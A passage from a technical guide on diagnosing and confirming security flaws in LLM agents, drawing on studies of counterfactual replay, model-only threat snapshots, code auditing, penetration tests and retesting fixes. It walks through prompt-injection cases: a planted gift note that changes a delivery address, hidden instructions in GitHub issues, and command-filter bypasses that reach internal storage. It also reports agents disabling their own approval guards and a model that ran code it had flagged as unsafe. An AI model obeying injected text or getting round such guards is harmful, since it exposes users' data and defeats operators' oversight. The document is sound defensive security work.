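DoVer counts a guess as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer than two succeed but the agent followed the edit in at least two, the guess is partly validated when the agent made more than 20% extra progress and refuted otherwise. All other cases are inconclusive. Across three sets of tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 234 guesses, of which 49 were validated, 16 partly validated, 46 refuted and 123 inconclusive.

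One refuted guess concerned an agent looking for a train's arrival time. The model's guess was that the agent had failed to find a data file, so DoVer told the agent to open it. The agent did so and still failed, because it had already opened that file in the original run. An inconclusive case involved an agent that needed to reach the bottom of a web page but had no tool for scrolling there, a defect that no edit to a message could fix. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

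An edit that repairs a failed run doesn't prove that the edited step was the only cause, since Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same failure. An assessor should also rerun the agent without any edit. If unedited reruns succeed 30% of the time, an edit that has no effect still has about a 22% chance of being followed by success in at least two of three attempts.

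In their November 2026 position paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more broadly for this kind of test. They point out that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened before it. They want researchers who blame an agent's history to use counterfactual replay, which means restoring the agent to an earlier state, changing only the part of the history in question and letting it continue. Researchers could also use an estimation method that they have validated against such tests.

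Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change, which an assessor could apply to the gift-note test:

| Change | Application to the gift note | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | Delete the planted instruction | Does the agent still change the address? |
| Change the source | Put the same words in Ana's own message | Does it matter who appears to have written them? |
| Use a placebo | Substitute a harmless note of the same length | Would any long note have this effect? |
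| Insert the suspected cause | Add the instruction to a run that had no gift note | Is the instruction enough to cause the change? |

The assessor must restart from before line 9 of the trace, where the address tool ran. Otherwise, the agent would have a clean history but the order would already have the attacker's address. The comparison is fair only if the order database, the agent's memory and the other inputs are the same in both versions.

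Restoring an agent exactly is difficult because the saved state can leave out something that affects later behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a model, which could have added its own variation. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

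An assessor should therefore compare a restored run with the original, not just with other restored runs. The differences in this experiment never changed the final score, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't measured how much such differences affect a real model. Exact replay may be impossible with a model hosted by another company. If so, the assessor can run both versions many times and compare how often each produces the harmful action.

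DoVer and similar methods need the operator's help because the agent must be able to save its state and resume from it. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs because they contained only the agents' messages. An outsider can do a rougher version, as in Carla's case, by starting a new session and changing one input. The agent may then take a different path before it reaches the step of interest, so the outsider needs more repetitions.

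### Testing the model apart from the rest of the agent

If an injected instruction contributes to a flaw, the operator needs to know whether the model is unusually easy to fool or the software around it gives a fooled model too much power. An assessor can investigate by testing the model and the software separately.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) tests models with "threat snapshots". A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the orchestration code has to send it all the context it needs each time. A threat snapshot reproduces the context of one call, including the system prompt, the conversation and the tool definitions. It also specifies where to insert an attack and how to score the model's output from 0 to 1. No tool runs, so a missing permission check or an account with excessive permissions can't affect the score.

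Their benchmark, b³, has ten imaginary applications, each with three levels of defence: a basic prompt, a stronger prompt with more surrounding material, and the basic prompt plus a second call in which the same model acts as a judge. Players of an online game contributed 194,331 different attacks, and the researchers selected 210 of the strongest, 21 for each application. They ran each attack five times at each level, which makes 3,150 scored attempts for each model or setting. The overall score is the average score across these attempts.

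Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models. Turning on reasoning made most of them more resistant to attacks, but larger models weren't consistently safer than smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is now less useful than the method. The comparison between open and closed models is uneven, because companies that host closed models may add their own filters.

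To use the method on the shop's agent, the assessor needs the finished prompt from the model call that followed the gift note. They send it to the model many times, with and without the planted instruction, and count how often the model outputs a request to change the address. They can also try other models. In a separate test, the operator gives the orchestration code a fixed request to change the address. The table shows how to combine the results.

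| | Model rarely requests the change | Model often requests the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Software blocks the request** | Neither test reproduces the flaw, so one of them probably left something out | The model is weak, but the software contains this attack |
| **Software carries out the request** | The model's resistance is the only protection | Both are weak |

If neither test reproduces the flaw, the live agent may have stored memories that the copied prompt lacked, or a parser may be turning harmless output into a harmful call. The model itself may also still be the cause, since Wicaksono and colleagues' results suggest that a model can score well in isolation and still fail as part of an agent.

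A better model would help little in the insurer's case, because Carla's request doesn't indicate that policy 4418 belongs to someone else. Even a model that resisted every injection might open the policy.

Threat snapshots leave out how the attack reached the model. Bazinska and colleagues note that a snapshot can measure how a poisoned document affects the model, but not how likely the agent is to retrieve that document. An assessor without the full prompt sent to the model would have to guess its contents, and an attack that fails with the guessed prompt may still succeed with the real one.

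## Finding the cause of a flaw with the source code

In the insurer's case, the agent would behave the same way whether the cause was a missing ownership check or an over-broad service account. Source code can show which one is the cause. If the tool's code requests permission from the document store under the service account's name instead of Carla's, the account is the cause, and the operator should pass the customer's identity to the store in every tool that uses it.

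Finding the relevant code is often harder than reading it. OpenClaw's repository contained 16,433 files when Zhang and colleagues scanned it in June 2026, too many for anyone to read closely. A harmful tool call from a test or trace gives the assessor a place to start.

### Following a tool call back through the code

In the gift-note test, the shop's support agent changed the address on Ana's order. The permission matrix also showed that Ana and Ben could each change the address on the other's order. The assessor searches the repository for the address tool's name and finds this code (invented, and cut down to the relevant lines):

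```python
def run_tool(call, session):
    if call.name not in AGENT_TOOLS:
        raise NotAllowed(call.name)
    return TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)

def change_address(order_id, new_address):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order.status == "shipped":
        raise TooLate(order_id)
    orders.set_address(order_id, new_address)
```

The function `change_address` makes the harmful change. The dispatcher, `run_tool`, runs every tool the model requests. Its input `call` holds the tool's name and arguments, and `session` identifies the signed-in customer.

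The assessor traces the order number and the new address back through the code. The dispatcher took them from `call`, which the parser had filled from the model's output. The prompt for that output contained Ana's question, the order record and the gift note. Nothing in the code determines which of those texts the model used, so the assessor cannot trace the values any further by reading the code.

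Programmers call this kind of search taint analysis. They mark untrusted data as tainted and follow it to operations where it could do harm. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) warns that the traditional version doesn't transfer directly to LLM agents. The paper's auditing tool, NeuroTaint, uses a full log of the run to reconstruct which untrusted text influenced which action. In the shop's case, the trace links the new address to the gift note, since the address appears nowhere earlier. Without a trace, the assessor would have to assume that any text in the prompt could have produced any argument.

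Next, the assessor inspects each guard between the model's output and the order database. One guard checks that the tool is on the agent's list, and another checks that the order hasn't shipped. Both work, but neither checks the customer's identity. The dispatcher receives Ana's identity in `session` but doesn't pass it to `change_address`, so that function can't check whether she owns the order.

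The assessor also has to read the functions that this code calls, because `orders.set_address` might contain its own check. Zhang and colleagues found that in OpenClaw's authorisation flaws, a check usually existed somewhere in the code, but often in a helper function away from the operation it should have protected. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing agents' code, distinguishes three cases: untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation directly, code in between blocks it, or validation limits what gets through. A search for the operation's name finds all three, so the assessor has to read the code around each result to tell them apart.

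Zhang and colleagues suggest three questions to ask wherever outside data enters an agent. What data can the attacker control, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between them? They also list five places where a guard belongs:

- before text enters the prompt or memory
- before an argument reaches something that will execute it
- before an action touches a file or other resource
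- before a request, log entry or error message goes out
- before a caller reaches a function at all

The shop's agent lacks two of these guards. Nothing checks whether a customer is allowed to change a given order, which explains how Ana could change Ben's address. The prompt builder also adds gift notes to the prompt as if they were trustworthy, and no later guard checks whether the customer wanted the change. Adding only an ownership check would therefore not stop the gift-note attack.

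Finally, the assessor looks for other code with the same defect. Every tool runs through `run_tool`, so the look-up and refund tools don't receive the customer's identity either. This resolves a doubt from the permission matrix, in which the agent refused to show Ben's order to Ana. The look-up tool has no ownership check, so only the model's refusal protected the order. The refund tool, which the assessor couldn't test on the live service, has no check in the agent's code, although the payment service might make one.

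The assessor then searches for everything else that calls `orders.set_address`. Suppose the shop's website calls it too, but checks ownership first. The flaw would then have arisen because the developers put the check in the website instead of the shared function, and nobody repeated it when they connected the agent.

Software can do much of this searching. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a system that starts from a list of sensitive operations and works backwards through their callers. In 11 agents, it found 1,566 paths that might carry text from a skill to such an operation. It then ran the agents to find out which paths were real flaws. *Agent Audit* searches only within single functions. It treats their inputs and the model's replies as untrusted, traces them to dangerous operations, and multiplies its confidence in a finding by 0.2 if the code cleans the data with a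 known method. A search confined to `change_address` would probably miss that another function had dropped the customer's identity.

### IBM's test of a GitHub assistant

In May 2026, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research published an account of two penetration tests they ran on proprietary agents in 2025. They describe the test of the GitHub assistant in more detail.

A developer starts this assistant by adding a special tag to a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue. The assistant copies the repository to its own machine, and one or more agents read the issue and all its comments and look for the faulty code. A majority vote or a language model then picks the best diagnosis. If the developer has enabled editing, more agents write a fix for a person to review. The agents can browse files and run a limited set of commands.

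The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor can only read the code and write issues, while an owner can also change the repository. They report four main findings about the assistant:

**False error reports.** When the error message in an issue didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could report an invented error, get the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match, and so influence the repair it proposed. Attackers could also practise on their own repositories before attacking someone else's.

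GitHub displays formatted text, but the assistant read the raw text underneath, so an attacker could hide instructions in a link that had no visible words. A user who tagged the issue might never have seen those instructions, which undermines the development team's earlier argument that tagging an issue means consenting to anything the agent then does.

**A faulty command filter.** The assistant could run only commands on a permitted list, which the developers had based on the commands it often used in benchmark tests. Some permitted programs can start other programs. The developers had blocked one feature that allows this but overlooked others, so an attacker could use a permitted program to run anything. This fits the weakness class called "incomplete denylist", which accounts for 16 of the 446 published OpenClaw flaws that Zhang and colleagues studied.

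The assistant's container (its closed-off part of the host machine) was weakly isolated. The testers used the faulty filter to open a connection from the container to an outside server. From inside the container, they found that it could reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of users' repositories.

Eykholt and colleagues don't say which findings came from the application code or the infrastructure diagram, so the third column of the table is an inference from their description of the assistant.

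| Finding | What black-box access could show | What the code and diagram could explain (inference) | What needed access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| False error reports | Diagnoses and repairs that followed an invented error | How the prompt combined the issue with the repository's code | Nothing |
| Hidden instructions | The assistant acting on text that readers couldn't see | That the application passed on the raw text | Nothing |
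| Command filter | A connection arriving at the testers' server | Which commands were permitted, and which features the developers had overlooked | Nothing, though access confirmed that the attacker could run more commands |
| Weak isolation | That the container could connect to the outside | Which storage and services the container was connected to | What the container could in fact reach and read |

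The code probably helped most with the command filter. Someone with the code could read the list of permitted commands and look up what each program can do, while an outsider would have had to find them by trial and error, with each attempt passing through several agents and a judging step. The false error reports and hidden instructions are much easier to discover from outside, and the diagram may have helped the testers know where to look once inside the container.

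The filter also shows why it's useful to check the code itself rather than a description of it. Eykholt and colleagues report in one passage that the filter checked permitted commands for banned options, and in another that it skipped the list of banned patterns whenever a command was permitted, so an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one. These may have been two separate checks. The paper doesn't make this clear, but someone reading the filter's code could find out.

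The monitoring system did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The assistant ran on a cloud platform that the company already used for other applications, and the developers had relied on the platform's existing security. Neither the assistant's behaviour nor its code would reveal why monitoring failed.

In a footnote, Eykholt and colleagues write that white-box access was not required but "accelerated the analysis", and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information by interacting with the assistant. These claims are plausible and come from experienced practitioners, but they don't report how many hours the analysis took and had no comparison group working without the code. Because they had the code, they couldn't observe which flaws they would have missed without it.

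### IBM's test of an agent-building platform

The other test covered a platform where users build chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them at a randomly generated address. Eykholt and colleagues don't mention having source code for it. Two of the tools could run any Python code on the platform's machines. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to the outside, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

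The feature for building custom tools had a debugging screen that ran a user's code without involving the model, so a better model could not have prevented this. The testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services inside the container, which had no limits on outgoing connections. Files also persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

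The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent. Someone reading the code would have found that the tools worked as intended. The danger came from combining those tools with a poorly isolated container, which the testers could examine only from inside.

### From intercepted messages to code in the Takedown study

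Assessors can sometimes obtain an agent's code without help from its developer. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, which help programmers write and run software. They called the agents A1 to A8 instead of naming them because they were still reporting flaws to the vendors. Five of the agents had public source code.

They first listed each agent's tools and the ways an attacker could get text into it. They then placed a proxy, which relays and records messages, between the agent and its model. If an agent didn't let them choose the model's address, they recorded its network traffic instead. They sent prompts designed to trigger different tools and watched for changes in the agent's settings files and databases. Any user of these agents could have done the same, so the records count as black-box evidence, even though they are as detailed as many internal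 traces.

The messages showed what each agent sent and received, but not how it was implemented. Lee and colleagues therefore read the public source code, starting with A3 and A1. They then reverse-engineered the closed agents, which means working out a program's logic from the version that users install. Similarities with the open agents made this easier. Parts of A4 and A5 ran on the vendors' servers, where the researchers couldn't inspect them, so for those parts they could rely only on the agents' observable behaviour.

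They reported 15 security issues to the vendors, not counting behaviour that the vendors considered intentional. Several were defects in guards:

- A4 permitted a command line if the name of a permitted command appeared anywhere in it.
- A3 let the model decide whether its own command needed the user's approval, so injected text could turn approval off.
- A1 kept its approval setting in a file that the agent could edit.
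- A3 and A8 ran tools that should have been disabled if the model asked for them.

An assessor tracing a harmful call through any of these agents would find a guard and have to read it closely to see why it failed. In A1, the guard's own code might look correct, because the defect is that another tool can change the guard's setting.

Nine of the 15 issues were in agents without public source code, five in A4 and four in A2. Source code may still have made a difference, because the agents had different designs and the researchers had already learned from the open ones where to look. None of the issues were in A5, but this is hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't reach part of that agent.

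One defect depended on software at two companies, the agent's developer and the model provider. Some agents rely on the provider to reject requests for tools that the agent hasn't offered. Lee and colleagues found that Anthropic's service didn't check for such requests, while those of OpenAI, Google and xAI did. Someone reading the agent's code could see that the agent didn't check for them, but not whether the provider did. The providers may have changed their services since 2025.

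### How often the cause lies in the surrounding code

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate flaws that involve a model from ordinary software flaws. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components from a bug-bounty platform for AI software. Five researchers then read the descriptions, demonstration attacks and patches.

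The study classified 2,772 of the records (96%) as unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 affected software built around LLMs, but an attacker could exploit them without the model doing anything. For example, one let an ordinary request write a file to the wrong place. Only 41 needed the model as a step in the attack. An earlier version of the study put this number at 205, which suggests that it is hard to decide which flaws depend on the model. The 96% figure also shouldn't be applied to agents, because the components included general machine-learning software.

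The 41 vulnerabilities are more informative about agents. Ma and colleagues sort them by what the surrounding software did with the model's output.

| What happened to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The software executed it as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| The software ran it as a database query | 7 |
| It chose a tool or supplied a tool's arguments | 7 |
| The software displayed it as a web page or other formatted content | 4 |
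| A parser or dispatcher handled it unsafely | 3 |

Ma and colleagues attribute these 41 vulnerabilities to LLMs because no attack works without one. But developers fixed all 41 by changing ordinary code, so the root cause was in the code around the LLM each time. The fixes changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other 75 vulnerabilities, though they were typically still within one file.

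Someone tracing a flaw can easily stop too early. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, ran database queries written by the model, and a malicious query could create files. An automated repair tool tried to fix this by searching the query for forbidden words. This check also blocked harmless queries that contained a word such as "attach". The developers instead configured the database to refuse the unsafe operation, however the query was worded.

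The other example is ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat application that displayed web content from the model without removing dangerous parts. The repair tool cleaned messages at a point in the program that some messages bypassed. The developers restored the cleaning at the last stage before display, which every message passed through. In both cases, the repair tool treated the model's output as the problem, but the defect was in the software that acted on it.

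OpenClaw's record is similar. Of the 446 published flaws that Zhang and colleagues studied, 77 were authorisation bypasses, the largest class. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, and 30 let an attacker insert system commands. These faults are familiar, but the agent's access to the user's files and credentials makes them more serious.

Neither study can show how often an agent's harmful behaviour comes from its model. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws that a developer can patch, and probably leave out a model's general tendency to follow injected text. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 130 OpenClaw advisories because they couldn't find the code change that fixed them. But the studies show that an assessor who finds a model in the chain of events should keep looking for a defect in the code that runs after it.

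### Causes that the code doesn't reveal

The shop's code shows that the gift note reaches the model, but not whether the model would obey it one time in ten or one time in a thousand, because the code would be the same whichever model the shop used. Researchers measure this rate by attacking running agents, as in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and collected 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents that used 22 different models.

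It can be hard to tell how much of a flaw comes from the model and how much from the prompt. IBM's testers found that the GitHub assistant treated false error reports as true. Its prompt may have contained an instruction to treat the issue as correct, which an assessor could check in the code. Or the model may have tended to accept detailed error messages regardless of the prompt. To find out, the assessor would have to change the instruction or the model and repeat the test.

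Zhang and colleagues exclude from their code audit any failures that depend on the model's judgement or come from the deployment around the agent. The weak isolation in both IBM tests is a deployment failure. A repository may include instructions for setting up a container, but the assessor has to inspect the running container to learn what it can reach.

Permission settings can be faulty even when the code applies them correctly. OpenClaw lets users set permissions for the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool, with complicated rules about which setting takes priority. Eykholt and colleagues, who examined its code in February 2026, point out that users can easily grant more access than they meant to. An audit may miss this mistake because the policy is valid and the code follows it, so the assessor has to ask what the user intended.

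The code in the repository may also differ from the code that is running. OpenClaw usually has the same permissions as the person who starts it, and it can reach its own program files and settings. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could, in theory, make the agent edit those files and turn off its own security features. Someone reading the repository would then see working security features that the running agent no longer had. The assessor should therefore compare the files on the running machine with those in the repository before deciding whether a piece of code caused the flaw.

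## Confirming a flaw, its extent and its fix

The shop's developers want to know what the assessor has established about the missing ownership check. The assessor might claim that customers can exploit the flaw in the running service, that it also affects the look-up and refund tools, that customers have no other way to change someone else's order, or that the developers' fix removes the cause. These claims need different evidence, and only some require the source code.

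### Exploiting the flaw in the deployed agent

One successful attack is enough to prove that the flaw is exploitable. In the permission-matrix tests on the live service, Ana changed the address on Ben's order. If the shop's rules forbid customers from changing each other's orders, this result is proof, whatever the code looks like and even if the assessor is wrong about the cause.

An attack that succeeds in an isolated copy proves only that the copy is vulnerable, so the assessor also has to show that the live service matches the copy. A trace can support the claim that the live service is vulnerable if it records a real attack, preferably with a matching entry in the order database. Code alone makes that claim plausible at most, because a setting, another guard or an outside service may block the attack.

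The assessor should also show that the guard was switched on during the test. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents whose guards inspect each command before passing it to a shell, the program that runs it. Alongside the live attacks, Li ran controls in which harmless commands should run and forbidden ones should not. All 56 controls gave the expected result, so a disabled guard can't explain the successful attacks. Li counted attacks separately if the agent's default mode already allowed the action, since those attacks bypassed nothing. Where the agents had restrictions, 32 of 33 attacks succeeded against agents using GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 against agents using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

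Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Across all of Li's live trials, 12 attacks failed with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In nine, the model never issued a command. In two, it reworded the command in a way that triggered a request for approval. A guard blocked the command as written in only one. An assessor who recorded only the outcomes might have credited the guards with all 12.

### Finding other affected paths

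Source code is most useful here for finding places to test. In the shop, these include the look-up and refund tools, which also lack an ownership check. If a direct call to one of these tools succeeds on another customer's order, it confirms that the tool has the flaw too.

Without the code, the assessor can still test every tool they know about, but they may miss one that only staff or another agent can reach. They also can't tell whether two similar symptoms have the same cause. Traces help a little because they can show which other tools call the database with the shop's service account.

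A defect in a shared library can affect several agents. Li found that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both rely on an open-source parser that can parse a second command as part of the first, so their guards never check the second command. Li also replayed 33 published attacks against the guards of all eight agents, with each guard configured to allow only reading. Continue's guard allowed two, while those of Cline and Qwen Code each allowed 21. A published attack on one agent is therefore a low-effort first test for another.

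### Ruling out further paths

Failed attacks cannot prove that every attack would fail, and traces cover only recorded runs. With the code, the assessor can reason about inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if every change to an order goes through one function, and that function checks ownership correctly, a customer cannot bypass the check by rewording a request.

This conclusion holds only if the assessor has found every piece of code that can change an order, including scheduled jobs and any tools that the program loads while running. The ownership records must also be correct, the running service must use the code that the assessor read, and no other system can have separate access to the order database.

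Even a mathematical proof of a guard's security holds only under certain conditions. Li's guard, ShellPlan, turns a command into a structured plan, checks the plan and runs that same plan without a shell. Li proves that approved plans can start only certain programs and write only certain files. The proof assumes that programs outside the agent's workspace are trustworthy and that the programs ShellPlan has rules for behave as described. It doesn't cover other programs an operator might allow, such as build tools. ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 attacks in Li's test collections, but Li lists cases outside the guarantee, including one involving a repository's internal records.

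An assessor should write "we found no other path in the code we reviewed" rather than "no other path exists", and state the conditions.

### What static analysers find and miss

Assessors often use static analysers to look for further paths in a large repository. ClawAudit, a set of rules by Zhang and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence of how well this works on a single agent. It adds 47 rules to Semgrep, an analyser that matches patterns in code, and 30 to CodeQL, which turns a program into a database that users can query. One rule flags functions that build a file path from a value with a name like "input" or "filename" without checking that the path stays inside the permitted folder.

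Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules using the 229 of their 446 OpenClaw advisories that were published before April 2026, then tested the rules once on the other 217. The table gives each set-up's recall, the share of advisories it detected.

| Set-up | 229 advisories used to write the rules | 217 held-out advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep with its general rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit's rules added | 65.5% | 66.8% |
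| CodeQL with its general rules | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit's rules added | 79.0% | 75.1% |

ClawAudit's rules did about as well on the held-out advisories as on the earlier ones, so they weren't just matching details of old cases. Their advantage over Semgrep's general rules was largest for flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code. ClawAudit's rules detected 13 of the 15 flaws involving symbolic links (files that point to other files), while Semgrep's detected none.

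But the test behind these recall figures was lenient. It covered only the files that developers later changed to fix each flaw, and a finding anywhere in one of those files counted as a detection, even if it concerned an unrelated problem. A rule that flagged something in every file would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because fixes often move code around, and they acknowledge that it can overcount. The benchmark does not include scans of the fixed files, which would have given some idea of how many detections were accidental. The paper's appendix also reports finding a reference to the fix for only 365 advisories, which is hard to reconcile with the 446 in the benchmark.

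On live code, the analysers produced far more findings than anyone could easily check. Zhang and colleagues ran ClawAudit on the whole OpenClaw repository and got 3,473 findings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. At five minutes per finding, checking the Semgrep list alone would take about 290 hours. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool and judged three from each to be true, or 12% overall. A finding counted as true if the code matched the pattern the rule was meant to find, so these six may not be exploitable. The sample was spread across the rules, and the rules that fired most often had no true findings in it, so the share among all findings may be below 12%.

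Many of the false alarms came from using variable names to guess what an attacker controls. A variable called "path" might hold a customer's text or a fixed setting the operator chose. The rules also missed some checks that developers had put in separate helper functions. All six true findings came from narrow rules that each detect a specific mistake.

Some questions had no answer in the code. A list of banned commands that lacks an entry looks the same in the code as a complete one, and ClawAudit detected only six of 16 such flaws with Semgrep and eight with CodeQL. The gap that Eykholt and colleagues found in the GitHub assistant's command filter was of this kind. Analysers also could not reliably determine who should own a record or which pieces of text were secret. To judge these cases, an assessor needs to know what the developers intended.

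Other questions depend on what happens during a run. Zhang and colleagues give three examples: whether an attacker can influence a web address, whether a stored memory later returns to the prompt, and whether a permission check runs before the first side effect. They suggest recording typical runs and using the records to decide which findings to examine first.

An analyser may also report no flaws because its search did not finish. On the OpenClaw repository, 21 of CodeQL's 104 general security queries, including its standard query for command injection, did not finish within four hours. An assessor should list unfinished searches in the report.

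Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much reassurance a clean search provides. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that one more flaw remains. If CodeQL with ClawAudit's rules would detect it 75.1% of the time, and the assessor correctly dismisses every false alarm, the chance that the flaw is there after a search finds nothing is

(0.5 × 0.249) / (0.5 × 0.249 + 0.5) ≈ 0.20.

For a type of flaw with 50% recall, such as an incomplete list of banned commands, the chance is about 33%. The real figures are probably higher, since the recall is likely overstated. The figures also apply only to OpenClaw and to the kinds of flaw that people had already reported.

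*Agent Audit* reports finding 40 of 42 known flaws, compared with Semgrep's ten, but on a small benchmark built by the tool's developers. Agent Audit hides findings when its confidence in them is below 0.30. A dangerous operation inside an agent's tool starts at 0.90, but drops to 0.18 if the code uses a method that Agent Audit recognises as making the input safe. One such method only checks a value's type, which wouldn't stop malicious text, so an assessor looking for every path should also examine the hidden findings.

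AgentSecGraph, the tool in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, finds sensitive operations in code, such as running a command or deleting a file, and collects evidence about their inputs and possible guards. It does not decide whether the code is vulnerable. In 67 repositories, it found 23,866 operations. It traced an input to 41% of them and found a possible guard for 13%, but found no information about the privileges any of them would run with.

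The project then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on use. These results illustrate how such barriers can keep suspicious code from leading to a working attack. However, one in 22 isn't a reliable estimate of how often such behaviour is dangerous, because the 22 weren't a random sample and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

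The same problem affects static analysis of ordinary software. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers and found that the flaws they detect are rarely exploitable. It also found that developers usually evaluate these tools on custom benchmarks that are too small for a reliable assessment.

### Checking that the reviewed code is the running code

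An assessor who has read the code still needs to show that the live agent runs that code. This check should cover everything that can change the agent's behaviour, including parts that operators often keep outside the repository.

| Item | What to compare or record | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The identifier of the code snapshot used for the running release, against the snapshot reviewed | The service runs an older or newer version |
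| Build digest | The fingerprint of the running package, against that of a package built from the reviewed code | The package contains local changes or a different library |
| Configuration | Settings exported from the running service | The operator overrode the defaults in the repository |
| Feature flags | The value of each switch for the test account at the time of the test | A guard is on for some customers and off for others |
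| Hosted prompts | The prompt's version and the finished text sent to the model | Someone edited the prompt without releasing new code |
| Model version | The exact identifier that the provider returns | A general name now refers to a newer model |

A build digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file does. If two packages have the same digest, the assessor can be confident that they are identical. A mismatch needs investigation but may be harmless, because packages built from the same code can contain different timestamps. If the operator can't reproduce the package exactly, the next best evidence is the build system's record of which commit produced it.

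The assessor should collect these details before and after the tests, in case something changes during testing. During a gradual release, some servers may run the new version while others still run the old one, so each trace should record the version that handled the request. An outsider usually has to rely on the operator for these details, and a version number on a web page is weak evidence of what is actually running.

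Li's study shows how difficult it can be to match code versions exactly. Li recorded a digest for the main file of one agent, Roo Code, and exact release numbers for several others. But for Cline, Continue and OpenCode, the isolated guard came from a development version dated 12 November, while the live tests used a numbered release, so the two sets of results may concern slightly different code.

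The assessor also has to test settings in combination. On its own, the read-only sandbox in OpenAI's Codex CLI prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases in which Li misused permitted programs. When Li also added rules allowing certain commands, the agent ran matching commands outside the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 cases produced lasting file changes. The read-only setting was still on, so someone who checked only the configuration file would have recorded the agent as sandboxed.

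The model version can change the result as much as the code does. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five models by replaying 43 real attacks from public GitHub pages. Four never carried out an injected instruction, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, did so in eight cases, one of them only partly. Testing a Luna-based agent with one of the other four models would have missed the problem.

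### Retesting the fix

Suppose the shop's developers release version 4.7.3 with this fix (invented, like the original code):

```python
def run_tool(call, session):
    if call.name not in AGENT_TOOLS:
        raise NotAllowed(call.name)
    arguments = {"customer": session.customer, **call.arguments}
    return TOOLS[call.name](**arguments)

def change_address(customer, order_id, new_address):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
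    if order.owner != customer:
        raise NotAllowed(order_id)
    if order.status == "shipped":
        raise TooLate(order_id)
    orders.set_address(order_id, new_address)
```

The assessor first repeats the original attack on the old version to check that the test still works, then runs it on the new version. Both runs should use the same model, prompt and settings. Ana's request to change Ben's address fails on the new version, but the model may have refused it, in which case the new check never ran. The assessor should therefore also use a fixed model output to send the old harmful tool call directly. Li similarly used fixed outputs with four agents to separate faults in their guards from permissive default settings.

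Testing a guard with a fixed tool call usually takes few repetitions because the guard is ordinary code. An attack that depends on the model must be repeated many more times, since one that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 14%.

Next, the assessor tries variants, which might reword the request, put it in an attachment, use another tool or change the tool's arguments. One variant gets past the shop's fix and lets Ana change Ben's address again. If the model adds its own "customer" argument with Ben's identifier, the dispatcher uses that value instead of Ana's identity, because the later entry in the list replaces the earlier one. An outsider might never guess the argument's name, but someone reading the new code could spot the problem quickly. The developers can fix it by adding the signed-in customer last.

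Fixes that target individual attacks often fail to stop variants. Mistral Vibe had 15 checks for particular programs, but its guard still allowed 20 of the 55 cases in which Li misused permitted programs. An early version of ShellPlan allowed 32 of the 55 because it had no rules about how each program could be used.

To inspect the changed guard, the assessor also reads the code before and after it. They check that the guard runs before the side effect, that every caller goes through it, and that an error doesn't let the action proceed. They also look for later code that can reverse the guard's decision. In Qwen Code, Li found that one check correctly recognised a risky command and required approval, but a rule the user had set for a harmless command then changed the decision to "allow".

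The gift-note attack needs its own retest, because the ownership check doesn't stop it. If the developers now ask customers to confirm each new address, the assessor should check that the confirmation shows the actual address and that text in a note can't supply the answer.

Finally, the assessor checks that normal tasks still work. Ana should still be able to change her own address, and staff may need to change it for her. With the shop's fix, the dispatcher sends a customer argument to every tool, so the look-up tool would fail for everyone if the developers forgot to update it.

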